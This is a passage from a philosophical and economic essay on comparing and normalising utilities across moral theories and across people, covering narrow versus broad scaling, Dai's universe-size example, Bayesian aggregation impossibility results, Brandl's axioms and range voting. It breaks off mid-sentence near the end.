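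The commenter's version, which keeps the random dictator but equalises the variance, handles double counting better. With credences of 90% and 10%, each theory has a 90–10 distribution over the values 0 and 1, so both have a standard deviation of 0.3. Scaling therefore favours neither, and the final weights are 9 to 1. The correction isn't exact with more than two theories. If three completely opposed theories have credences of 80%, 10% and 10%, their standard deviations are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the first outweighs each of the others by 6 to 1 instead of 8 to 1. On Armstrong's scale it would be 36 to 1.

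Neither version helps Ann. If she were the dictator she would buy the elephant, so it gets a probability of one half. Armstrong's scale gives her a unit of 5 and Bob a unit of 0.5, which are also their standard deviations. Her utilities therefore get a tenth of the weight of Bob's, as they did on the zero-one scale, and she gets 1% of the food. She could object that it is unfair to reduce her share because of what she would have done as dictator, since nobody was ever going to put her in charge.

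## Whether the scale should change with learning or with the options on offer

A planner who computes units from a collection of options has to choose which decisions the collection covers. It could contain only the options in the present decision, so that the units change from one decision to the next. Or it could cover every decision that might come up, with one set of units for all of them. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, borrowing terms from Sen, call these narrow and broad scaling.

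Lockhart's principle is narrow, because it equalises ranges within each situation. Under the broad version, which Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer, we calculate a theory's range or variance within each set of options the agent might face, average the results using the prior probability of facing each set, and scale all theories to have the same average. Sepielli suggested putting all conceivable options into a single pool instead. But on many moral views, an option has no single value to put into the pool, because how good it is depends on the alternatives. For example, saving one child is admirable if the alternative is to save nobody, but not if we could just as easily have saved two.

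### A cycle between three options

Narrow scaling can lead an agent in a circle. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, an agent divides its credence between three theories, which assign these values to three new options:

| | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory R | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Theory S | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Theory T | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

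Suppose only A and B are available. Each theory then has just two values, and narrow scaling makes the gap between them the same for every theory. (This is true for any of the statistics if the two options have equal weight.) The agent therefore chooses whichever option has more credence behind it:

- Between A and B, theories R and T favour B, with a total credence of 0.7.
- Between B and C, theories R and S favour C, again with 0.7.
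- Between C and A, theories S and T favour A, with 0.6.

So the agent chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C. If money is slightly good on all three theories, an agent who has A will pay a small fee to swap it for B, another to swap B for C, and a third to get A back. It then has A again but has paid three fees, which is worse on every theory.

An agent can avoid this by looking ahead. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) defines the value of an action on each theory by assuming that the agent's later actions will follow its compromise between the theories. Suppose that declining a swap ends the trading and that the agent knows which swaps are coming. It can predict that if it has C, it will pay to return to A. Swapping B for C therefore amounts to swapping B for A, which it doesn't want to do, so it pays one fee and stops at B. But the result still depends on where the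 agent starts. Given the same offers in the same order, an agent that starts with B will stop at C, and one that starts with C will stop at A.

Broad scaling removes the cycle. If each pair of options is equally likely to come up, every theory has gaps of 1, 1 and 2, so all three have the same average range and keep the values in the table. The credence-weighted totals are 0.9 for A, 1 for B and 1.1 for C, so the agent prefers C to B, B to A, and C to A. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord count the cycle as a reason to reject narrow scaling, but not necessarily a decisive one.

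### Decisions with unequal stakes

They put more weight on the argument that narrow scaling gives every theory the same stakes in every decision. Whether to tell a lie may matter little on a utilitarian theory and a great deal on a Kantian one, and narrow scaling can't represent this difference.

Suppose an agent has equal credence in the two theories. On Monday it can tell a white lie, which is 1 unit better than the truth on the utilitarian theory and 100 units worse on the Kantian one. On Tuesday it chooses between two charities, one of which is 100 units better on the utilitarian theory and the other 1 unit better on the Kantian one. Narrow scaling produces a tie on both days. If the agent tosses a coin each time, its expected gain on each theory is half of the 101 units at stake. Under broad scaling, a unit counts equally on both theories because their average ranges are the same. The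 agent then tells the truth on Monday and follows the utilitarian theory on Tuesday, gaining 100 of the 101 units on each theory.

If the agent has slightly more credence in utilitarianism, narrow scaling makes it follow that theory on both days. Any theory with more than half the credence determines every choice between two options. This is why Lockhart's principle allows Sophie, who has 99% credence in utilitarianism, to lie to the murderer at her door. But it would also have her lie to spare a stranger a minute's wait, however wrong lying is on the absolutist theory.

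Broad scaling is much harder to apply than narrow scaling. The agent has to know not only how the options in front of it compare, but also how the stakes compare with those of all the other decisions it might face. Suppose the agent believes that decisions like Monday's make up 1% of all decisions instead of half. The Kantian theory's average range then falls from 50.5 to 1.99, which multiplies its weight by about 25. In this example the agent would still choose the same options on both days, but its choice could easily change if the options were more closely matched.

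Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord accept this drawback because they are looking for a standard of correctness, not a procedure. The argument from unequal stakes seems stronger than the argument from cycles, because looking ahead to later trades doesn't solve the problem it raises. An agent who plans Monday and Tuesday together can get the better result, but only by treating them as a single decision, which is already a step towards broad scaling.

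### Regret after rescaling

To apply a broad scale, an agent needs the probability of each decision it might face, and these probabilities change as it learns. If it uses its current credences, every new fact changes the scale. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord find this hard to accept if the scale is supposed to describe how theories really compare, since that shouldn't depend on what the agent has learned.

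It also leads to choices that the agent knows it will regret. Suppose the two people in the running example are equally credible theories. The first gives A, B and C utilities of 1, 0 and 0, and the second gives them 0, 1 and 0.5. The agent uses variance normalisation, weighting each option by the current probability that the agent will end up with it. At first these probabilities are 0.1 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.05 for C. A's total is 3.33 and B's is 3.21, so the agent orders A. This raises A's probability to 0.9 and lowers B's to 0.05. B now has the higher total, as we saw with the planner's forecasts, so the agent pays a small fee to change its order. B's probability then rises to 0.9 and A's falls to 0.05, which gives A the higher total again. The agent could have foreseen this before it ordered anything.

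One argument for using current credences is that the correct scale already varies from person to person, because people have different priors, so perhaps it could also vary between one person's decisions. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord acknowledge this and say that the rest of their arguments would still work. But they regard the regret as a serious additional problem, so they use a fundamental prior that never changes.

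This requires a prior that already gives a probability to every decision the agent could ever face, including decisions about things nobody has yet imagined. When the agent first hears of a new moral theory, it has to work out what the theory's average stakes would have been before the agent had any evidence. It must also keep using the prior to set the units even after learning that the decisions it faces are nothing like the ones it expected.

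### A universe of unknown size

Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and moral uncertainty, gave Armstrong an example of what can happen when new evidence arrives but the scale stays fixed. Suppose an agent has equal credence in average and total utilitarianism, but doesn't know how many people the universe can support. On the total view, the difference between the agent's best policy and some baseline is 1 in a small universe and 999 in a large one. On the average view, it is 1 in both. If the two sizes are equally likely, the expected difference on the total view is 500, so the agent divides that view's utilities by 500.

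Once the agent learns how large the universe is, total utilitarianism's scaled stakes are either 1/500 = 0.002 if it is small or 999/500 ≈ 2 if it is large, while average utilitarianism's are still 1. If the theories conflict over the whole policy, the agent follows the average view in a small universe and the total view in a large one. Total utilitarianism would need more than 99.8% of the agent's credence to prevail in the small universe, but only slightly more than a third in the large one. The swing would be much greater if the large universe had a probability of one in a thousand and stakes of a million, since total utilitarianism's scaled stakes would then be about 0.001 or 1,000.

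This violates equal say in whichever universe turns out to be real. But before the agent learns the size, there is a good reason on both theories to accept something like it. Suppose the agent allocates half of its resources to each theory, and value is proportional to resources. The agent could give average utilitarianism all of total utilitarianism's share in the small universe, and give total utilitarianism nine tenths of average utilitarianism's share in the large one. Total utilitarianism's expected value would rise from 250 to about 475, and average utilitarianism's from 0.5 to 0.525.

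Dai's *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018) restates an earlier argument of this kind. A total utilitarian should have traded away influence in our universe for influence in universes with far more resources, so perhaps they should now act as if they had made that deal. Dai adds that a total utilitarian may not accept this. One reason is that nobody made the deal. Someone who first considers total utilitarianism after learning that the universe is small never had anything to gain from a large one, so it is hard to see why they should give up influence under a deal they never made.

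### Scaling after the facts are known

The agent can avoid the swing by setting the scale after it learns the size of the universe. Total utilitarianism then has scaled stakes of 1 in either universe. But rescaling can conflict with plans the agent made earlier. Suppose it has 60% credence in average utilitarianism and 40% in total utilitarianism. Before learning the size, its best plan is to follow the total view in a large universe, because 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 is greater than 0.6. If it learns that the universe is large and then rescales, the comparison becomes 0.4 against 0.6, so it follows the average view instead. An agent that foresaw this would give something up to bind itself to the original plan.

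It might even pay to remain ignorant. Suppose total utilitarianism's overall stakes are 1 in a small universe and 3 in a large one, while average utilitarianism's are always 1. The agent has equal credence in both theories and chooses between two projects. On the total view, the first project is better by 1 in a small universe and by 1.5 in a large one. On the average view, the second project is better by 0.6 in either. The table shows how much each project is worth on the theory that favours it:

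| Universe | First project, scaled before learning | First project, scaled after learning | Second project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Large | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An agent that can't find out the size of the universe uses the original scale and chooses the first project, which has an expected value of 0.625 compared with 0.6 for the second. If the agent learns the size and rescales, it chooses the first project in a small universe and the second in a large one. On the original scale both choices are wrong, and the expected value is 0.55. If the agent had learned the size but kept the original scale, it would have made the opposite choices and got 0.675. Free information therefore harms the agent, by its own earlier standard, only because the agent changes its scale in response.

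A theorem by the economist Roger Myerson suggests that these conflicts are hard to avoid. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, considers rules for choosing from a set of possible utilities for a group. The important condition is linearity. It means, roughly, that the group can expect the same utilities whether it chooses before or after finding out which of several situations it is in. If a rule satisfies this condition and always picks a Pareto-optimal result, it must be utilitarian. (A weaker condition, combined with independence of irrelevant alternatives, also allows egalitarian rules.)

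We can see why by supposing that the agent will face either Monday's decision or Tuesday's, with equal probability. If its weights are fixed, the weighted sum for a plan is the average of the sums for the two decisions. The agent maximises that average by maximising each sum separately, so planning ahead makes no difference. Planning ahead does make a difference under Nash's solution, if both theories get 0 when they fail to agree. If the agent applies the solution after learning which decision it faces, each theory's favourite option gets an even chance, and each theory gets 25.25 units in expectation. If the agent applies it in advance to the whole plan, each theory gets 50 in expectation.

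Myerson's theorem gives planners a strong reason to keep the weights fixed, but it doesn't show how to find them. Dai's problem also remains, because fixed weights cause the swing in influence. An agent can use one set of weights to give theories equal stakes on average beforehand or in whatever situation it finds itself in, but generally not both.

### A separate scale for each possible fact

In reply to Dai, Armstrong tried to get both by scaling separately for each possible fact. Before learning anything, the agent calculates a theory's stakes for a small universe and for a large one, then divides the theory's utilities in each universe by the corresponding stakes. In Dai's problem, the agent divides total utilitarianism's utilities by 1 in the small universe and by 999 in the large one. Total utilitarianism then has scaled stakes of 1 in both, and learning the universe's size doesn't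 change the divisors because the agent fixed them in advance.

Armstrong himself noticed that averaging the separately scaled utilities does not give the same result as scaling by the average stakes. Separate scaling gives total utilitarianism less weight in large universes and more in small ones, which matters whenever the agent has to act before it knows the universe's size. Suppose the two sizes are equally likely, and the agent can choose to save either two people if the universe is small or a hundred people if it is large. On the total view, these options save one and fifty people in expectation. After separate scaling, the first is worth ½ × 2 = 1 in expectation and the second ½ × 100/999 ≈ 0.05. The agent would choose the first even if it were certain that total utilitarianism was true. Dividing by different numbers in different universes is not a positive affine transformation, so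 the agent is no longer using the theory it started with.

*Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that if the context can change an agent's credences in moral theories freely enough, and the agent's choices are sufficiently responsive to those credences, the agent can violate even the weak Pareto principle. This principle requires the agent to prefer *b* to *a* if every theory does. For example, suppose one theory rates *a* at 5 and *b* at 6, while another rates *a* at 1 and *b* at 2. Both rate *b* higher, but if the context makes the agent judge *a* only by the first theory and *b* only by the second, *a* wins by 5 to 2. Separate scaling is a similar mistake because it uses two different units within a single comparison.

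The agent would also have to decide which facts get their own scale. If the set of available options counts as one of those facts, the method becomes narrow scaling and the cycle returns. Armstrong asked whether there was an obvious improvement and promised to think more about it, but did not settle the question in that exchange.

### Choosing when to set the scale

In another exchange with Dai, about zero-one normalisation, Armstrong accepted that the process is inconsistent over time and proposed to do it only once, at a specific time. Dai objected that we would almost certainly regret this, which suggests that something is wrong with the idea. Armstrong replied that any scale based on differences in future expected value has this problem, and gave an example with two utility functions. The first will settle at 0 or 1 within a day, and after that nothing can change it by more than one ten-billionth.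 The second is 1 if somebody performs the same action every day for ten years, and 0 otherwise. Today both have a range of about 1. In two days the first function's range will be tiny, so an agent who waits until then to set the scale will multiply that function's weight by a factor in the billions.

This is a good reason not to rescale every day, but it doesn't determine which day to choose. Armstrong admitted that even an idealised moment in the past would be one more choice of time. He also suggested that "regret" has an unusual meaning here, because it concerns the weights we give to our own preferences. But the agent who swaps A for B and back again loses money whether or not we call its attitude regret.

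Dai also pointed out that such a scale depends on what the person setting it can do. Someone who could take over the universe would have far more at stake on a total utilitarian view than someone who controls one eight-billionth of it. On a view with strongly diminishing returns, the difference might be only a factor of two or a hundred. Two people with the same moral beliefs would therefore weight these views differently if one were more capable. Armstrong thought this appropriate, because the range is meant to measure how much it matters on each view whether the person promotes or opposes it. That makes sense as a measure of stakes, but someone who becomes more powerful can then have a reason to change the balance between their values without learning anything about ethics.

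A commenter under *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested that the agent could divide some of its resources between the theories now, perhaps equally, and leave most of the negotiation until people understand better how to combine values. The agent would judge a scale by how well it works until then. This is sensible for money or land, which the agent can divide and save. It doesn't help Sophie, who has to answer the murderer now and can't divide her answer between two theories.

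## When people disagree about the probabilities

An agent that learns something replaces one set of probabilities with another, but people in a group can hold conflicting probabilities at the same time. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover such disagreement, because each lottery's probabilities are given as part of its description. If Ann thinks a policy will probably work and Bob thinks it will probably fail, a planner needs a probability distribution to work out what the policy is worth, even on the zero-one scale, which doesn't need probabilities to set anyone's unit.

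### A bet that both sides want

Suppose Ann and Bob can bet on a race between two horses. The winner of the bet gains 1 unit of utility and the loser loses 2, on a scale that the planner accepts for both. Ann is 80% confident that the first horse will win, and Bob is 80% confident that the second will. Each expects to gain 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 by backing their favourite, so both want to bet.

Now suppose they both gave Ann's horse the same probability *q*. Ann would expect *q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 3*q* − 2, and Bob would expect (1 − *q*) − 2*q* = 1 − 3*q*. These add up to −1 whatever *q* is. Ann would want the bet only if *q* were above ⅔, and Bob only if it were below ⅓, so they would never both want it. They agree to bet only because they hold beliefs that can't both be right.

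In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel, although each values winning at 1 and dying at −5. So each must believe that his chance of winning is more than five-sixths. They claim that the gentlemen's agreement gives society no reason to favour the duel, but not that society should stop it.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls agreement that rests on conflicting reasons "spurious unanimity". In one example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some hope that foreign goods and techniques will end the old way of life, while others want to keep it and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Mongin argues that a planner must have reasons for ranking one option above another, and that a preference is not itself a reason. The planner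 can therefore find reasons only in the beliefs and values behind people's preferences, which conflict in this case.

If Ann and Bob are entitled to take risks with their own welfare, that is a good reason to let them bet, but it doesn't show that a planner who cares about both of them should choose the bet for them.

People can also agree on a decision rule for conflicting reasons. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment both accept a two-thirds rule because each side believes that more than two thirds of the voters are with it. A group could likewise accept a normalisation because each member expects it to favour them, so unanimous support doesn't always show that the normalisation is fair.

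### Why one planner can't respect every agreement

To allow for differing beliefs, economists use a framework that Leonard Savage published in 1954. An act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, such as each result of the race. If a person's preferences over acts satisfy Savage's axioms, those preferences determine a unique probability for every event and a utility function that is unique up to a positive affine transformation. The person ranks acts by their expected utility.

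Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, asked whether a group could also make decisions in this way. They required the group's beliefs to depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values. They also required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share, and never to choose an option when everyone prefers another. They proved that, under these conditions, one person's beliefs must always become the group's.

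In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) obtained a similar result without requiring the group to combine beliefs and values separately. He assumed that the planner and every member of the group satisfy Savage's axioms, and that the planner respects unanimous preferences. His *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* gives a sharp version for two people whose probabilities differ and whose utility functions are neither equivalent nor exactly opposed, in a framework where outcomes can be lotteries with agreed probabilities.

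- If the planner only has to prefer whatever both people strictly prefer, the planner must copy one person's probabilities and utilities completely.
- If the planner must also side with a person who has a strict preference when the other is indifferent, no ranking meets the conditions.

We can see why by considering prizes that matter to only one person. Suppose a planner must choose whether Ann gets a prize if her horse wins or if Bob's does, and Bob doesn't care which. Ann prefers the first option, so a planner who respects her preference must consider her horse more likely to win. But if the prize is for Bob and Ann doesn't care which horse it depends on, the planner must consider Bob's horse more likely to win.

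The same conflict appears in the weights. By Harsanyi's reasoning, the planner's expected utility for every act must be a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's expected utilities, with weights *a* and *b*, each utility calculated from that person's own probabilities. Let *q* be the planner's probability that Ann's horse wins.

1. A prize worth 1 to Ann alone, which she gets if her horse wins, has an expected utility of 0.8 for her. It must therefore add 0.8*a* to the planner's total.
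2. The planner values the prize at *a* when it is certain, so at *qa* when its probability is *q*. This means that (*q* − 0.8)*a* = 0.
3. A prize for Bob alone on the same condition gives (*q* − 0.2)*b* = 0.
4. Since *q* can't be both 0.8 and 0.2, at least one weight is zero.

In larger groups, Mongin's theorem requires technical conditions to ensure that people's beliefs or values are diverse enough, because a compromise is sometimes possible without them. If no person's probabilities are a weighted combination of the others', the planner must copy somebody's utilities. If the utility functions are independent in a similar sense, the planner must copy somebody's probabilities.

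A planner could keep the Pareto condition by adding up people's expected utilities, each calculated from that person's own probabilities. Yves Sprumont axiomatised a rule of this kind in 2019, using zero-one utilities. In the bet, Ann's and Bob's utilities both become 1 for winning, ⅔ for not betting and 0 for losing. Each expects 0.8 from betting. The total is 1.6, compared with 1.33 for not betting, so the planner chooses the bet.

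But this planner doesn't have a single set of probabilities and a single utility function for outcomes. If we assign each horse a 50% chance, the rule gives Ann's utilities a weight of 1.6 if her horse wins and 0.4 if it loses, and gives Bob's utilities 0.4 and 1.6 in the same two cases. The bet looks good because the planner gives more weight to whoever wins it. After the race, a planner who gives both people equal weight will regret the bet whichever horse has won. Armstrong's proposal to scale theories separately for each possible fact had a similar problem, because the exchange rate between theories depended on the facts.

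Giving up expected utility for individuals as well doesn't generally help. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves another impossibility result for a more general class of preferences.

### Agreement about outcomes and their chances

Gilboa and colleagues instead weaken the Pareto condition. They count an act as a lottery only if everyone agrees on the probability of each of its outcomes. If everybody is indifferent between two such lotteries, the planner must be indifferent too. The condition doesn't apply to the bet, because Ann and Bob disagree about who will win.

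Harsanyi's theorem still covers these lotteries, so the planner's utility function must be a weighted sum of individual utility functions. More surprisingly, the planner's probabilities must also be a weighted sum of individual probabilities, with weights that add up to 1. Suppose everyone gives some event a probability of ½. They are all indifferent between receiving a prize if the event happens and receiving the same prize if it doesn't. The planner must be indifferent too, and so must also give the event a probability of ½. Since events can always be divided into less probable ones, Gilboa and colleagues extend this argument to show that the planner's probability for any event depends linearly on everyone else's.

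With equal weights on utilities, the bet has a total of −1 under every average of Ann's and Bob's beliefs, so the planner rejects it. With unequal weights, the planner may accept it. If Ann's utilities count four times as much as Bob's and the planner adopts her beliefs, the total is 4 × 0.4 − 1.4 = 0.2. But the planner then accepts the bet because it will probably benefit Ann at Bob's expense, regardless of whether Bob wants to bet. The theorem does not fix the weights on utilities or on beliefs, and it excludes negative weights only under further conditions.

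The restriction also excludes some cases where the disagreement is harmless. Suppose Ann is 60% confident that a new road will help them both and Bob is 90% confident, and either probability is high enough to justify building it. Both would still want the road if they adopted the same belief. In 2014, Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and Schmeidler proposed a condition that supports the road but not the bet. Their condition is that the group should prefer one option to another if everyone does and if they would all still prefer it under at least one shared belief.

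People can also agree spuriously when they share a range of probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes a reform that gives Ann a utility of 30 in one state and −70 in another, while Bob gets the reverse. Both consider any probability from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible for each state. If each assigns 0.8 to the state that favours them, each expects a utility of 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10, so neither has to rule out the reform. But their average utility is −20 in both states, so a planner who refuses to rule out the reform because neither of them does will keep an option with a negative average at every plausible probability.

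Even agreement on exact probabilities may not be enough if people have different evidence. In *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, Brandl (2020) adapts an example by Mongin and Marcus Pivato in which three horses seem equally likely to win. One bet pays Ann and Bob a dollar each if horse 1 or horse 2 wins, and another pays them a dollar each if horse 3 wins. Ann privately learns that horse 1 can't run, and Bob privately learns that horse 2 can't. Each now gives both bets a 50% chance, so the planner must be indifferent between them. Yet their combined information shows that horse 3 is certain to win.

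Averaging the probabilities in the usual way gives the horses chances of 25%, 25% and 50%, so the bets still look equally good. A geometric average instead gives horse 3 a probability of 1. It is calculated by multiplying Ann's and Bob's probabilities for each horse, taking square roots and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that a group must combine beliefs geometrically and values linearly to follow expected utility theory, update its beliefs by Bayes's rule, and meet weak Pareto and continuity conditions.

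Ordinary averaging conflicts with Bayes's rule because the result depends on whether people average their probabilities before or after learning something. Suppose Ann gives three horses probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, while Bob gives them 10%, 10% and 80%. Then they both learn that horse 3 can't run. If they average first, the group's probability for horse 1 becomes 0.35/(0.35 + 0.15) = 70%. If they update first, Ann's becomes 75% and Bob's 50%, so the average is 62.5%. The geometric average is about 63% in either order, but it lets one person rule out a possibility for the whole group by giving it zero probability, even by mistake.

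### Averaging beliefs and adding scaled utilities

Brandl combines Gilboa and colleagues' approach with relative utilitarianism. The planner gives each event the average of people's probabilities, leaving out anyone who is indifferent between all acts. The planner then puts each person's utilities on the zero-one scale and adds them. The bet totals 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and not betting totals 1.33, so the planner rejects the bet.

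Brandl derives the rule from six axioms:

- *Restricted monotonicity.* Suppose Ann is indifferent between all acts, and the group is indifferent between two of them. Ann then forms new preferences and comes to prefer one of the two. If her new beliefs give each act the same chances of each outcome as the group's beliefs did, the group must prefer that act too. Together with faithfulness, this implies Gilboa and colleagues' condition, so the planner must combine beliefs and utilities linearly. It also prevents Ann's preferences from changing how much other people count relative to one another.
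- *Faithfulness.* If everyone is indifferent between all acts, so is the group. This stops the planner from adding the preferences of an imaginary extra member.
- *No belief imposition.* Nobody can make the group adopt their exact beliefs, unless the group would hold those beliefs anyway. This rules out a planner who adds everyone's utilities but always uses Ann's probabilities.
- *Continuity.* Small changes in people's preferences lead to only small changes in the group's. This is needed to exclude negative weights on beliefs and extra weight for people who share exactly the same preferences.
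- *Independence of redundant acts.* As in Dhillon and Mertens's axiom, people's opinions about redundant acts can't affect how the group ranks the others. This makes each person's weights on the zero-one scale constant, whatever their beliefs and preferences are.
- *Anonymity.* Swapping people's names changes nothing, so everyone has the same weight.

The proof requires at least three people and four outcomes, and doesn't cover cases where all utility functions are the same or exactly opposed. It therefore doesn't strictly apply to a bet between two people, although the planner can still use the rule in that case.

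Brandl's theorem goes further than Gilboa and colleagues' because it leaves no weights to choose. But it gives people an equal say about facts as well as values. If Ann has examined both horses and Bob has relied on a dream, a planner who averages their beliefs ignores evidence. *Bayesian social aggregation, almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) objects that choosing the group's beliefs is an epistemic problem, while choosing how to combine utilities is an ethical one, so there is no reason for one theorem to solve both. It mentions work by Mongin and Pivato that uses weaker Pareto conditions to justify adding utilities without restricting the group's beliefs.

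This objection is convincing, since equal concern for people doesn't imply equal confidence in their forecasts. A planner who separates the two problems may even have to reject a belief that everyone shares. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it and put it back. Suppose 1% of the balls are white. Someone who has drawn a white ball thinks there is only a 1% chance that the number of white balls drawn is even, because the other ball would have to be white too. If both people report this probability, the planner can infer that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even.

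### Whose beliefs set the scale

With variance normalisation, beliefs affect both how much an act is worth and how much each person counts. To separate the two effects, suppose Ann's utility is 1 unless a flood destroys her house, in which case it is 0. Bob's is 1 unless a drought ruins his crop, in which case it is 0. Ann thinks the flood has a 50% chance and the drought 10%, while Bob thinks the opposite. The planner also has a gift that would certainly add 0.1 to the utility of whoever gets it. The table shows its value after we divide by the standard deviation due to the weather:

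| Beliefs used for the scale | Ann's standard deviation | Bob's standard deviation | Gift to Ann | Gift to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Bob's | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Their average | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Each person's own | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Everyone agrees about the gift, but a planner who uses Ann's beliefs gives it to Bob, and one who uses Bob's gives it to Ann. Adopting someone's beliefs can therefore give that person's preferences less weight. On the zero-one scale, the gift has the same value for both, whatever anyone believes about the weather.

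In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord justify using one fixed credence function for everybody by citing the conflict between coherent group preferences and the Pareto condition. Judging the bet by one distribution avoids the impossibility results, but sometimes overrides what everyone wants.

Changing the common forecast then changes both the expected value of flood protection and how much each unit of Ann's utility counts. If the flood has probability *p*, preventing it is worth *p* to Ann before scaling. After dividing by her standard deviation, √(*p*(1 − *p*)), it is worth √(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Raising *p* from 0.1 to 0.5 makes protection five times as valuable before scaling but only three times as valuable afterwards, because her standard deviation also rises, from 0.3 to 0.5. A planner who revises the forecast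 to make it more accurate therefore also changes how much Ann counts in decisions unrelated to the weather.

### Honest reports under different beliefs

It is an open question whether some form of variance normalisation can allow for differing beliefs and still give people no reason to misreport their preferences. Dietrich's theorem and the 2022 and 2025 papers discussed above don't settle it, since they concern how to form group beliefs and which agreements to respect. But we can work out what happens in a simple model.

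Suppose, as in the argument from voting power, that a person has only a little influence. The chance that their report changes the decision between two options is then proportional to the gap they report, and the benefit to them if it does is the true gap. To find their expected benefit, we multiply the reported gap by the true gap for each pair of options, weight the result by how likely they think it is that the choice will be between those two, and add up all the pairs. If the weight of a pair is the product of the two options' weights, this sum is the covariance between reported and true utilities. When the planner uses the same weights to fix the variance of the report, the covariance is largest if the report is proportional to the truth, so the person does best by reporting honestly.

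This stops being true when the planner and the person use different weights. In the running example, person 1's utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0. Suppose the planner gives each option a weight of ⅓, but person 1 thinks C is unlikely to be in contention and uses weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. Person 1's best report is then 1, 0 and 0.35. Overstating C's utility reduces the variance of the report, so the planner widens the gap between A and B, which is the gap person 1 expects to matter. The false report increases person 1's expected benefit by about 6.5%.

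If the planner calculates the variance from person 1's own weights, honesty about utilities is again the best policy. But person 1 can now gain influence by lying about beliefs, since pretending to think A unlikely reduces their standard deviation. The planner could discourage this by rewarding accurate forecasts, as long as each person valued the reward more than the influence they could gain by lying. To set a large enough reward, the planner would have to know how much each person cares about it compared with the decision, which people could also misreport.

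## What normalisation does to voting and preference learning

A planner who asks people for their utilities, normalises the answers and picks the option with the highest total is holding an election. With zero-one normalisation, this is a form of range voting, in which each voter grades every option between 0 and 1 and the grades are added. Voting theorists have worked out how the winner of such elections depends on the list of candidates, and when voters gain by misreporting what they want.

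### An option that everyone likes least

Suppose three of five voters prefer X to Y, and the other two prefer Y to X. If X and Y are the only options, each voter's scale contains only a 0 and a 1, so X wins by 3 to 2. Now Z becomes available, and everybody considers it the worst option:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three voters | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Each of the two voters | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
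| Total | 3.2 | 4.7 | 0 |

Y now wins, although nobody wants Z and nobody has changed their mind about X and Y.

This violates Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the group's ranking of X and Y to depend only on how each person ranks those two. Fixing the list of options in advance would not satisfy the condition, because the group's ranking of X and Y could still change if people changed their minds about Z.

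The reversal is not obviously a mistake. The three voters hardly mind getting Y instead of X, while the other two mind a great deal. The grades for Z show that each of the three would take Y for certain over a gamble on X with more than a 10% risk of Z. Like many others, Pearce (2021) thinks, in *Individual and Social Welfare*, that Arrow should not have imposed independence on ethical methods of combining preferences. Pearce blames this on the influence in economics of logical positivism, the view that a claim has meaning only if logic or observation can verify it.

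### What each position gives up

The economist Paul Samuelson conjectured that Arrow's theorem, which concerns rankings, would still hold if we used utilities, which also contain information about strength of preference. The reason is simple if independence applies to pairs of options, because we must then compare X and Y without considering any other option. A positive affine transformation can turn any two different utilities for X and Y into 1 and 0 or into 0 and 1, depending on which is higher, so we can learn only which of the two the person prefers.

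Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, proved Samuelson's conjecture for people and groups with von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, assuming that the method of combining them satisfies a continuity axiom, and showed that the conjecture is false without this axiom. Few planners would want to give up continuity, because a tiny change in one person's preferences could then cause a jump in the group's. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, no normalisation can satisfy both the Pareto condition and independence without creating a dictator, whether it scales each person's utilities separately or everyone's together.

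Supporters of zero-one and variance normalisation therefore give up independence. They give up less of it with zero-one normalisation, where only a person's best and worst options affect how much their other preferences count.

Nash's solution measures gains from the disagreement point, so its comparison of two options also depends on a third outcome. It also produces group preferences that don't follow expected utility. With options A, B and C and disagreement at C, it ranks a 25–75 lottery between A and B strictly above getting either option for certain, but a lottery's expected utility can't be higher than the utility of its best prize.

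A planner who treats the weights as an ethical judgement can keep independence by giving up Arrow's assumption that preferences are the only information available. Sen defended this approach, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, whereas Arrow held that comparing people's utilities "has no meaning". A planner who can measure how much better off each person would be with X than with Y can rank the two without knowing anyone's opinion of Z. But the planner has to compare people's utilities, and those who distrust the planner's judgement have no formula to check it against.

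### Why range voting becomes approval voting

So far the voters have been honest. In a large election each of them has only a little influence, so we can reuse the earlier model of honest reporting. If *u* stands for a voter's true utilities, *r* for the grades they report and *p*ᵢⱼ for the relative chance of a close race between options *i* and *j*, the voter's expected benefit is proportional to the sum, over all pairs, of

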